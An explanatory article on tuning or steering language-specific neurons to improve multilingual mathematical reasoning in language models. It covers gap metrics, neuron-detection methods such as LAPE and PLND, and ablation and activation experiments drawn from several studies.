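# Tuning or steering language-specific neurons to improve multilingual reasoning in language models

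## The gap between English and other languages, and how to measure closing it

A large language model learns to predict which words come next by training on a very large body of text, most of it in English. Models such as ChatGPT, or Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen, can converse in dozens of languages, but they tend to solve fewer problems and refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Korean or Swahili than in English. The usual remedy is more training in the weaker language. However, many languages have little text to train on, and new training can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

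Since about 2024, several groups have tried a narrower approach, which is to change only language-specific neurons. These are units that a statistical or causal test ties to one language or a few, though a neuron tied to Korean, for example, may have other functions as well. The groups either train these neurons or alter their values while the model runs. Whether this works depends heavily on how one defines success, which is easier to get wrong than it seems.

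### What a model is made of, and what training changes

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For every token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, damps some of them with a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. A neuron is usually one entry in that longer list.

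Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. With x for the vector that enters the layer:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. *Gemma 4*, an online primer on Google's open model, lists the same components, so models released in 2026 still use the same basic design. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

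The fixed numbers inside the two parts are the model's weights, or parameters. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, and trains only the 131,000 entries of B and A. Neuron tuning trains only the weights attached to the selected neurons.

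The training method is a separate choice from which weights to update. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples. Continual pre-training resumes next-word prediction on raw text, such as Korean newspapers. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score can simply be whether the final number is right. Any of these methods can be used with a full update, a LoRA update or an update of a few neurons, so a gain after neuron tuning might come entirely from the data rather than the choice of neurons.

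Steering changes activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a fixed vector at some layer. It doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores the original model exactly.

### How far behind the other languages are

The strongest models have nearly closed the gap on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores on Global-MMLU, a translated exam across many subjects, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1%, 94.0% and 87.0%. There is also little room left to improve on this exam, because the earlier Fable 5.1 already averaged 94.0% accuracy over 42 languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

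The gap still appears on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated assistant tasks on a simulated phone (searching, emailing, managing a calendar) into ten languages and tested seven systems on them. All seven did worse outside English, by 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for the open model Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. Larger models within the Qwen family did not close the gap. Most of the gap was in tool handling rather than quantitative reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about mathematics.

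*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on mathematics in 18 less-supported languages. On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in these languages than in well-supported ones, and 4.86 points lower in Chuvash and Amharic. The gaps look small partly because the setup capped each answer at 2,000 tokens, many answers were cut off, and scores were low in every language. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 performed fairly consistently across languages, but small models often did not. Size is not the only factor, though. On the algorithmic puzzles in *XLGoBench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had the smallest average gaps of the models tested. Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps of the six non-English languages.

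Nearly all work on language-specific neurons uses open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, because experimenters need access to the model's internals. Three training studies give useful baselines for the lower end of that range. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) and *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Qwen3, which can answer directly or write out a long "thinking" passage first.

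| Model | Test | English | Other languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K (English), MGSM (others) | 81.2 | 58.7, mean of ten | *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after English-only reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 79.2 | 51.7, mean of ten | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | Global-MGSM | 93.9 | 86.2 Korean, 87.3 Japanese | Heo and colleagues |
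| Qwen3-8B, thinking first | Global-MGSM | 98.8 | 92.8 Korean, 96.5 Japanese | Heo and colleagues |

The Qwen2.5 rows are averages that include poorly supported languages such as Swahili and Telugu, so they are not directly comparable with the Korean and Japanese figures. Still, a deficit of 2 to 6 points leaves very little for an edit to recover compared with one of more than 20 points, so a technique that does well on the older model may not help the newer one.

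### MGSM and its relatives

The tests in the table are parallel benchmarks, which contain the same problems in every language, so a lower score in Thai cannot come from harder questions. MGSM, which Freda Shi and colleagues introduced in 2022, appears most often. They took 250 English word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic, and had people translate them into ten languages: Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. MSVAMP is a similar set in ten languages. PolyMath covers 18 languages at four levels of difficulty, from school problems to olympiads, with 125 problems per level.

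MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so a model that would get 60% of such problems right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 54% to 66%. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a gain of two or three points in one language, from a single training run, could still be due to chance.

MGSM also contains translation errors, which make a model look worse at Bengali than it is. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version, MGSMv2, and judged it nearly solved as a test of cross-lingual transfer, meaning how much of a model's English ability carries over. Translation errors affect newer benchmarks too. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 35% of the gap they measured to translation defects, 10% to faults in the automatic grading, and 55% to the agents.

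The raw gap is also a poor way to compare models, because a model that can't do arithmetic in any language has no gap. Bajpai and colleagues found that across twenty models, accuracy in English predicts accuracy in other languages almost perfectly (a straight line fits with R² above 0.94), so target-language scores mostly go up because models get better in general. They instead ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line through the success rates for each question. The slope measures how much of an English success carries over to the other language. On a knowledge and reasoning test, the slope rose from 0.58 for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to 0.77 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion, which indicates better transfer, even though the raw gap grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points.

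### The share of the gap closed

For an edit to a single model, a simple measure is the share of the gap closed:

share = (after − before) / (English − before)

where "before" and "after" are scores in the target language, the one the edit is meant to improve. A model that scores 50 in Thai and 70 in English, and reaches 60 in Thai after the edit, has closed half the gap.

The trouble is in the word "English". The experiment by Heo and colleagues shows how much can hang on it. They trained small Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation. The small model, the student, writes its own solution to a problem. A larger model, the teacher, then reads the solution, and its probabilities supply a reward for each token. In the "delta" variant the reward for a token is

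log(teacher's probability) − log(probability under the teacher's own base model)

where the base model is the teacher as it was before its training in reasoning. A token earns a high reward if that later training made the teacher favour it more. The aim is to pass on what the teacher learned about reasoning and leave out its general habits of style. The training set had 100,000 problems, a third each in English, Korean and Japanese.

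Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's Korean score when answering directly, averaged over PolyMath and Global-MGSM, from 40.9 to 51.9. Its English score before training was 55.1, so the formula gives 11.0 / 14.2, or 77% of the gap closed. But the same training also raised the English score to 63.6, and with that score the formula gives 11.0 / 22.7, or 48%. The gap between the two languages shrank only from 14.2 points to 11.7. Korean users got a much better model, but most of the improvement came from better mathematics overall rather than from fixing a weakness specific to Korean.

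This study includes the English score after training. If a study tunes a model only on target-language problems and takes its English score from the untuned model, it has no trained English score, so only the first calculation is possible. A fair comparison would train the model the same way on equivalent English problems and use the resulting English score.

A gap can also narrow because performance in English falls. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 English problems, then repeated the training with a parallel set in a second language added. The difference between English and the average of the other ten languages fell from 27.46 to 22.58 points. Their averages imply that the other languages rose by 4.1 points and English dropped by 0.8, so about a sixth of the narrowing came from the decline in English. Ratios of gains have a different weakness,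 because they inflate the scores of models that start with low accuracy. One such index divides the percentage gain in unseen languages by the percentage gain in the training language. The base version of the same model scored 1.95 on this index and the instruction-tuned version scored 1.23, although the instruction-tuned version ended up more accurate.

### The comparisons a claim needs

Suppose a team tunes 1,000 Korean neurons on Korean mathematics problems, and the Korean score rises by five points. Tuning any 1,000 neurons might have produced the same gain. The random-neuron control tests this by repeating the training on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, ideally with several draws from the same layers as the Korean neurons. If the score rises as much with random neurons, the Korean neurons' connection with Korean doesn't explain the gain.

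The gain may come from the training data rather than from the choice of neurons. If so, LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same problems should give a similar gain, and the team needs to run at least one of them. The team also needs to hold the volume of data constant. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, adding Russian versions of the English problems raised average accuracy over eleven languages from 54.24 to 57.87. Doubling the number of English problems, with no Russian, raised it to 55.82, so extra English data alone produced over two-fifths of the apparent benefit of adding a second language.

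After the edit, evaluations need to check whether the model still answers English questions in English, as well as whether its answers are correct. When *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* fine-tuned a model on problems translated into ten languages, an average of 66.7% of its answers to English questions were in English, with a standard error of 33.3 over three runs. Those figures are possible only if two runs always answered in English and one never did.

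The last check is on non-target languages, those other than English and the language the edit was for, because they can get much worse even when English barely changes. Heo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary distillation on English problems alone. In thinking mode, its English average fell from 70.4 to 69.4 and its Japanese average rose from 68.5 to 69.3. Its Korean average fell from 63.7 to 48.5, a loss that an evaluation on only English and Japanese would have missed.

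### The language of the answer

Benchmarks such as MGSM normally grade only the final number, so a model can get full marks on a Korean problem with a solution written in English. It may drift toward doing so because English reasoning tends to score higher. *DeepSEA* (2026) compared prompts that asked for reasoning in English with prompts in the question's own language, and most models scored higher with the English ones, especially in poorly supported languages. The difference was smaller on MGSM, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well either way. Some researchers suspect that models work partly through English internally whatever language they write in. Training can therefore raise a Korean score by teaching a model to stop using Korean, which doesn't help someone who reads only Korean.

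*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* proposes two extra scores. Language accuracy is the share of outputs that an automatic language identifier assigns to the question's language. Joint accuracy is the share that are both in that language and correct. On MGSM, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a language accuracy of 99.0% and a joint accuracy of 58.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 English problems with worked reasoning raised its mathematical accuracy on the English test from 81.2% to 87.2%, and the paper reports that it improved on MGSM too. But its language accuracy fell to 31.0% and its joint accuracy to 21.9%.

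The paper's remedy, M2A, adds reinforcement learning with rewards for staying in the question's language and for matching a reference solution in content. It kept the English gain and brought language accuracy back to 97.8%. Joint accuracy was 58.1%, the same as the untouched model's. M2A improved on supervised tuning, but the ten other languages gained essentially nothing over the untouched model.

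The delta distillation experiment has the same trap in a more inviting form. Heo and colleagues repeated the delta training with 100,000 English problems in place of the mixed set. Here are the results for Qwen3-1.7B answering directly, with the language of the answers measured on PolyMath only:

| Training problems | Korean score | Japanese score | Answers in Korean | Answers in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
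| None (starting model) | 40.9 | 37.2 | not reported | not reported |
| English, Korean and Japanese | 51.9 | 52.0 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| English only | 52.6 | 53.4 | 48.3% | 29.6% |

The English-only model is the more accurate one in both Korean and Japanese. It closed 82% of the gap to the starting model's English score in Korean and about 90% in Japanese. But it answered more than two-thirds of the Japanese questions in another language, often English.

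Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can bring accuracy in other languages close to that in English without getting the model to respond in those languages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, applied it to Qwen3-8B-Base and got about 80% or slightly more on a mathematics test in each of French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, against 85.7% in English. Only 1.5% of the responses were both correct and at least nine-tenths in the question's language. Their method rewards the model for writing a rising share of its reasoning steps in the target language, from 10% at the start to 95%. This raised the share of responses meeting both conditions to 77.1% but lowered accuracy alone by about two points.

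Two studies that both report "language consistency" may be measuring quite different things, depending on which part of the output they check. Wang's team scored the reasoning itself. For models in thinking mode, Heo's team checked only the text after the thinking passage, because the thinking was mostly in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered mostly in the user's language on a test of regional knowledge, but did 91 to 99% of its reasoning in English. A user may not mind that if the final explanation is readable.

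Moving the reasoning out of English does not have to reduce accuracy permanently, either. *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, a small model that reasoned only in English even on German questions, on a large set of German reasoning examples. The model then reasoned in German 96.5% of the time, but its average over six German tests fell from 63.5 to 55.8. Reinforcement learning with rewards for both correctness and language brought the average back to 63.7, with all of the reasoning in German. In Spanish, the same fine-tuning lowered the average from 66.0 to 62.5, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 63.0.

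## How language-specific neurons are found

Even a small open model has several hundred thousand neurons, so researchers who want to tune or steer the Korean-specific ones, for example, first need a rule for identifying them. Several rules exist, but they differ in what counts as a neuron and can select very different sets, so the "Korean neurons" in one study may have little in common with those in another.

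### Two meanings of "neuron"

Most recent open models have a gated feed-forward part. With x for the vector that enters it:

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xG) ⊙ xU) D

G, U and D are weight matrices, known as gate, up and down, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU, the nonlinear function, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from about −0.28 to 0. G and U produce the longer list, and D compresses it. The same formula, written as a sum over the entries j of the longer list, is

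FFN(x) = Σⱼ SiLU(x·gⱼ) (x·uⱼ) dⱼ

Each term is one neuron. Its weights are column j of G (written gⱼ), column j of U and row j of D. The two columns determine how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and the row is the vector it adds to the output in proportion to that response. LLaMA-2 7B has about 11,000 neurons in each layer and 352,000 in total, and each neuron has 12,288 weights. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and counts a neuron as active on a token when SiLU(x·gⱼ) is above zero.

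*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, in the attention part as well as the feed-forward part. This makes gⱼ, uⱼ and dⱼ three neurons rather than one, so "one percent of the neurons" can mean quite different sets of weights in two studies. In neuron tuning, the definition also determines whether training can change any attention weights.

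### LAPE: counting how often a neuron is active

Tang and colleagues call their method language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran Wikipedia text, 100 million tokens per language, through LLaMA-2 and through BLOOM, an open model with a more even mix of languages in its training text. For each neuron they recorded pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which it was active. They then divided by the total, so that the values for the n languages add up to one, and took the entropy of the result:

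qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

The score is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, ln n, for a neuron that is equally active in all of them. Here are three made-up neurons and three languages, for which the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10:

| Neuron | p, French | p, English | p, Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
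| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |

For neuron A, the normalised values are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which give a low entropy. Neuron B is active about equally often in every language, so its entropy is close to the maximum. Neuron C has the same entropy as A, because dividing by the total removes differences in overall activity. But C is active on only six French tokens in a thousand, so it probably does very little for French.

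That's why Tang and colleagues take the neurons with the lowest 1% of LAPE scores and also require an activation probability above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. Neuron A would pass and neuron C would fail. They assign a neuron to every language in which it exceeds the threshold, so it can belong to several.

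In LLaMA-2 70B, this procedure selected about 23,000 neurons. The counts per language add up to 34,527, so each "language-specific" neuron was assigned to about 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common, shared about a quarter of their neurons. English had only 836 neurons, compared with around 5,000 or 6,000 for each of the other six languages.

Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training text. Alternatively, LAPE may be poor at finding English neurons. It records only whether a neuron's value is positive, so it treats all negative values alike and overlooks neurons that are active in every language but take much higher values in one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of values instead. Replacing the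 values of the English neurons it found in Llama-3.1-8B with averages from other languages made the model much worse at predicting English text, while doing the same to LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect.

The scores also depend on which languages are compared. Suppose neuron A is also active on 55% of Spanish tokens. Adding Spanish to the comparison raises its score from 0.37 to 0.89. It looked specific to French only because the original set included no closely related language. The 1% cut always selects some neurons, even if none are strongly tied to a language.

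### PLND: measuring what a layer loses

Zhao and colleagues measure a neuron's effect instead of its activity. Their method, parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), scores neuron N on document c as

importance(N, c) = ‖layer output without N − normal layer output‖

"Without N" means with that row or column set to zero, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between the two outputs. A neuron counts as specific to Russian if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every Russian document in the corpus. Because a single document can disqualify a neuron, this should remove neurons that matter only for certain topics, such as football reports but not recipes. The corpora are unlabeled web text, ranging from 20,000 documents for Russian, Chinese and Spanish to 180,000 for English.

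Testing the 352,000 feed-forward neurons of a LLaMA-2 7B one at a time on 20,000 documents would be impractically slow, requiring about seven billion separate computations. The neurons can be tested in parallel because the feed-forward output is a sum with one term per neuron. Removing neuron j changes the output by exactly that neuron's term, and the size of the change is the absolute value of SiLU(x·gⱼ)(x·uⱼ) times the length of dⱼ. One normal run of the model produces all of these values at once.

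Importance is harder to measure in attention layers. A layer computes the relevance of one token to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding up the products. Zeroing one column of the query weights removes one product from each sum. Zhao and colleagues compute the products for all columns together, recalculate the attention weights with each product left out separately, and use the resulting change as that column's importance score. This is an approximation because it assumes that a larger change in attention weights means a larger change in the layer's output.

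A more basic problem with PLND is that its rule never compares languages. A neuron that matters for every text in every language would be selected for Russian, French and English alike. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap afterwards and found that related languages, such as French and Spanish, shared more neurons than unrelated ones. In Mistral 7B, another open model, the neurons common to all the languages made up 0.02% of the total, while the sets the researchers switched off in their main test were about 0.13% of all neurons. So a set that PLND selects for one language can include a sizeable minority of neurons that serve all the languages.

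### Ranking by average precision or by percentile

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treat each neuron as a crude language detector and measure how well it works. They take 500 short texts in each of six languages and average each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To score a neuron for French, they sort all 3,000 texts from highest to lowest average output. For each French text, they compute the share of texts up to and including it that are French. The mean of these 500 shares is the neuron's average precision for French. It is 1 if all the French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if they all come last.

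Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision for each language and the 1,000 with the lowest. They include the lowest group because an unusually low output on French text also identifies French, which LAPE can't detect if the values are negative. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish scores only about 0.5 for either, so this ranking favours neurons specific to a single language more than LAPE does. They report that the overlap between languages is below 5%. This is true of most pairs in their tables, but in the smallest BLOOM model French and Spanish share 168 of 2,000 neurons, or 8.4%.

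Their definition of a neuron is also broad. They count 1,359,872 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, which equals the total number of outputs from the attention and feed-forward weight matrices in its 32 layers.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, wanted a method that does not depend on the choice of languages. They score a neuron by how often its activation exceeds the 90th percentile of the overall distribution of activations, and take the top-ranked neurons for each language. The printed formula instead uses the neuron's own 90th percentile in that language, but every neuron exceeds that about 10% of the time, so the ranking makes sense only with a common cutoff. Because the method scores each language separately, adding a language doesn't change which neurons are selected for the others, but the method also can't distinguish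 a Hindi-specific neuron from one that is highly active in every language. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, they report that LAPE and the percentile method selected largely different neurons.

### Where the neurons lie

In the two early studies that rank neurons by activity, Tang et al. and Kojima et al. both conclude that language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last few layers. In the 80-layer LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer has nearly 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each.

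To explain this, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its internal vectors layer by layer. The vectors quickly became more similar across languages, were most similar in the middle layers, and then diverged. This suggests that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers convert that representation back into words. If so, tuning these neurons might help a model read and write Korean without much improving the reasoning in between.

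Even within these two studies, the pattern is less regular than the summaries suggest. In the 30-layer BLOOM model that Tang and colleagues examined, none of the 680 French neurons are in the first eight layers, and 474 are in the last three. Kojima and colleagues fitted curves to the layer positions of the top 1,000 German, French and Spanish neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. These curves start near zero and rise towards the last layers, with no cluster at the beginning.

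Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found the late pattern in three newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by the average size of their activations in each language. Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, while English ones were spread fairly evenly. All three models had undergone instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the researchers suggest that this training removes the early cluster. They describe the comparison with the older results as indirect because the models also differ. BLOOM shows the same late pattern without instruction tuning, which is evidence that tuning is not the whole explanation.

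Using PLND, Zhao and colleagues found fewer language-specific neurons in the attention parts of Mistral's middle layers, but a roughly constant number in the feed-forward parts at every depth. This pattern differs from those found with other methods, so where the neurons are found depends on the detection method.

### Switching the neurons off

Selecting neurons by their activity shows only a correlation, so Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and watched what happened. In LLaMA-2, this made the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text in the matching language, with a small effect on most others. They also had the 70-billion-parameter model answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The questions left out mathematics and coding. These are some of the average grades:

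| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Switching off random neurons made almost no difference, so the selected ones clearly matter for writing in these languages. With its Simplified Chinese neurons off, the model answered a Chinese question in a mix of Traditional characters and English phrases. But the effects also spread to other languages. Switching off the Spanish neurons hurt the model's French almost as much as switching off the French ones did.

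### Forcing the neurons on

Both teams also increased the neurons' activations. LLaMA-2 often answers non-English questions in English. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the target language's neurons to their average for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French. The quality grades changed less. Spanish rose from 3.51 to 4.02, most other languages rose slightly, and Vietnamese fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

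Kojima and colleagues fixed their 2,000 neurons at the median value for the target language. With no prompt, the smallest XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, then produced German 95% of the time, up from 0%. The effect was smaller in LLaMA-2 7B, where the average rate of producing the intended language rose from 14.5% to 35.7% across six languages. Both halves of the ranking contributed. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, fixing only the 1,000 top-ranked neurons for Chinese produced Chinese text 1% of the time, while fixing only the 1,000 bottom-ranked ones produced it 89% of the time.

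In their translation experiment, they asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it. Forcing the German neurons on raised the share of outputs in German from 0 to 66%, and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 2.6 to 17.7. But when the prompt named German, the model scored 32.8 without intervention, and forcing the German neurons lowered that to 24.4. Forcing the neurons helped by setting the output language, and it made translations worse when the prompt already specified that language. Some of this damage may come from overwriting the neurons' values. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that adding to the activations controlled the output language better than either team's replacement method.

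### Being active and being needed

A neuron can be active mostly on Chinese text and still be unnecessary for a task in Chinese. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with multiple-choice exams. They set to zero the neurons that LAPE selected for the language of each exam, and compared this with an equal number of random neurons. Accuracy is in percent:

| Exam | Unchanged | LAPE neurons off | Random neurons off |
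|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| C-Eval, Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| Belebele, Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 |

In all three languages, removing the LAPE neurons did less harm than removing random ones. The scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they have limited room to fall, but removing random neurons did lower them further. One likely reason is that a random draw includes neurons that are active in every language, which LAPE excludes by design. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most active 0.1% of neurons even from their random controls, because removing those damages performance overall.

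These results are consistent with the damage that Tang and colleagues found, because that test required the model to write fluent Chinese, while an exam requires it only to understand the question and choose an answer. LAPE neurons may well matter for writing but hardly at all for answering exam questions. Le and Li instead propose selecting neurons by tracing each one's contribution to the model's output. This method caused much larger drops in Vietnamese, but it also hurt English.

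Setting a neuron to zero may also not turn it off. Mondal and colleagues point out that negative activations can carry information, so zero is another value a neuron might take. On question answering, setting neurons to a low percentile of their usual range often hurt performance more than setting them to zero. A test that uses zeros can therefore make a neuron look less important than it is.

Researchers chose all these neurons using encyclopedia articles, web pages or short general sentences. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that activity on Wikipedia may not reflect what neurons do during a task. The neurons that respond most distinctively to Korean prose may not be the ones a model uses to work through a mathematics problem in Korean.

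## Tuning a few neurons on 400 documents per language

Zhao and colleagues introduced the practice of training only the neurons specific to a language. They switched neurons off to test a hypothesis about how models handle languages other than English, then trained the same neurons on a few hundred Wikipedia articles. According to their abstract, this improved the model's performance in the chosen language "without compromising others".

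### Solving problems in English

The hypothesis divides a model's layers into three groups. The early layers convert a question into English-like representations. The middle layers solve it, using attention to reason and the feed-forward parts to supply knowledge learned in many languages. The last few layers convert the result back into the question's language.

The first evidence came from decoding the model's intermediate vectors with the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final step, which produces next-token probabilities, to the vector from any layer. Zhao and colleagues used it on non-English instructions, took the 100 most probable tokens at each position, and labelled them with a language detector. English tokens became more common in the middle layers, and the language of the question became dominant again near the last layer. In Chinese Llama, a version of Llama with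 extensive further training in Chinese, the middle layers favoured Chinese whatever the language of the question. The hypothesis is therefore about a model's dominant language, which is usually English.

Labelling isolated tokens by language is error-prone, because a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, avoided this by using prompts with one obvious next word. For example, they asked LLaMA-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese character nor the English "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese character overtook it only near the end.

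Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because nearly 90% of the training text was English. On this view, "flower" appears because it is the nearest word to the concept, and the model never translates the text into an English sentence internally. The logit lens couldn't detect most of what the middle-layer vectors contained, because it had no bearing on the next token.

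### Switching neurons off, stage by stage

To test what the layers do, and not only what can be decoded from them, Zhao and colleagues also set neurons to zero in two open chat models, Vicuna 7B (based on LLaMA-2) and Mistral 7B. Zeroing all the neurons that PLND had selected for a language, about 0.13% of the total, lowered Vicuna's average summarisation score in languages other than English from 26.6 to 0.37. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

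They then removed neurons from one group of layers at a time. On XQuAD, a reading test, removing a language's neurons from the early layers lowered scores by about one point in English and more than seven in the other languages, in both models. This fits the idea that early layers convert other languages into something English-like, since English would need no conversion.

The choice of layers weakens this result a little, because the researchers tried four, six and eight early layers and kept the number that gave the largest contrast between Chinese and English on the same reading test. In Vicuna, removing Chinese neurons from the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by only 0.4 points, while removing them from the first eight lowered it by 10.6, so the large Chinese loss partly reflects this selection. The German score, which played no part in the choice, also fell by 9.6 points,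 though the Spanish score fell by only about three.

The middle layers matter most for mathematics. These are MGSM scores in percent, where "others" is the mean of German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian:

| Neurons set to zero | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Random, middle layers | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |
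| Language-specific, middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Language-specific, early and last layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| All language-specific except middle attention | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |

The English columns show the model's English performance after it loses another language's neurons. In Vicuna, removing these neurons from the middle layers lowered the English score by 13.2 points and the scores in the other languages by just under 10. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on English in the middle layers, so damaging those layers harms every language.

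That reading has two problems. English started with a higher score and lost a smaller proportion of it, about two-thirds, compared with three-quarters for the other languages. And in Mistral, using random neurons instead of language-specific ones lowered the English score nearly as much (6.8 points compared with 7.8).

A simpler explanation is that many of the selected neurons are not specific to their language, since PLND selects them without comparing languages. When the researchers removed Vicuna's "Spanish" neurons from the middle layers, its English reading score fell from 57.5 to 29.5, which suggests that English relies heavily on those neurons too.

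Zhao and colleagues checked for shared neurons in Mistral. When they kept on the neurons that each language shared with English, the average loss in mathematics outside English shrank from 8.0 points to 6.1, so most of that loss came from neurons not shared with English. But this check never turned off the middle attention neurons, and the table suggests that turning those off is what hurts English, so it doesn't show whether those neurons are language-specific.

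The evidence that attention and feed-forward parts do different jobs is also uneven. On X-CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, removing the middle attention neurons in Vicuna lowered the English score by 24.1 points and the scores in other languages by 9.2. Removing the middle feed-forward neurons lowered English by 0.3 points and the other languages by 2.0. The second result suggests that feed-forward neurons hold some language-specific knowledge, but the effect is small.

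The evidence is weakest for the last stage. If the final layers convert the answer into the user's language, removing their language-specific neurons should badly damage writing. But removing them lowered non-English summarisation scores by only about one point in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. The near-total collapse in the first experiment must have come mostly from removing neurons in earlier layers, or from removing them throughout the model at once.

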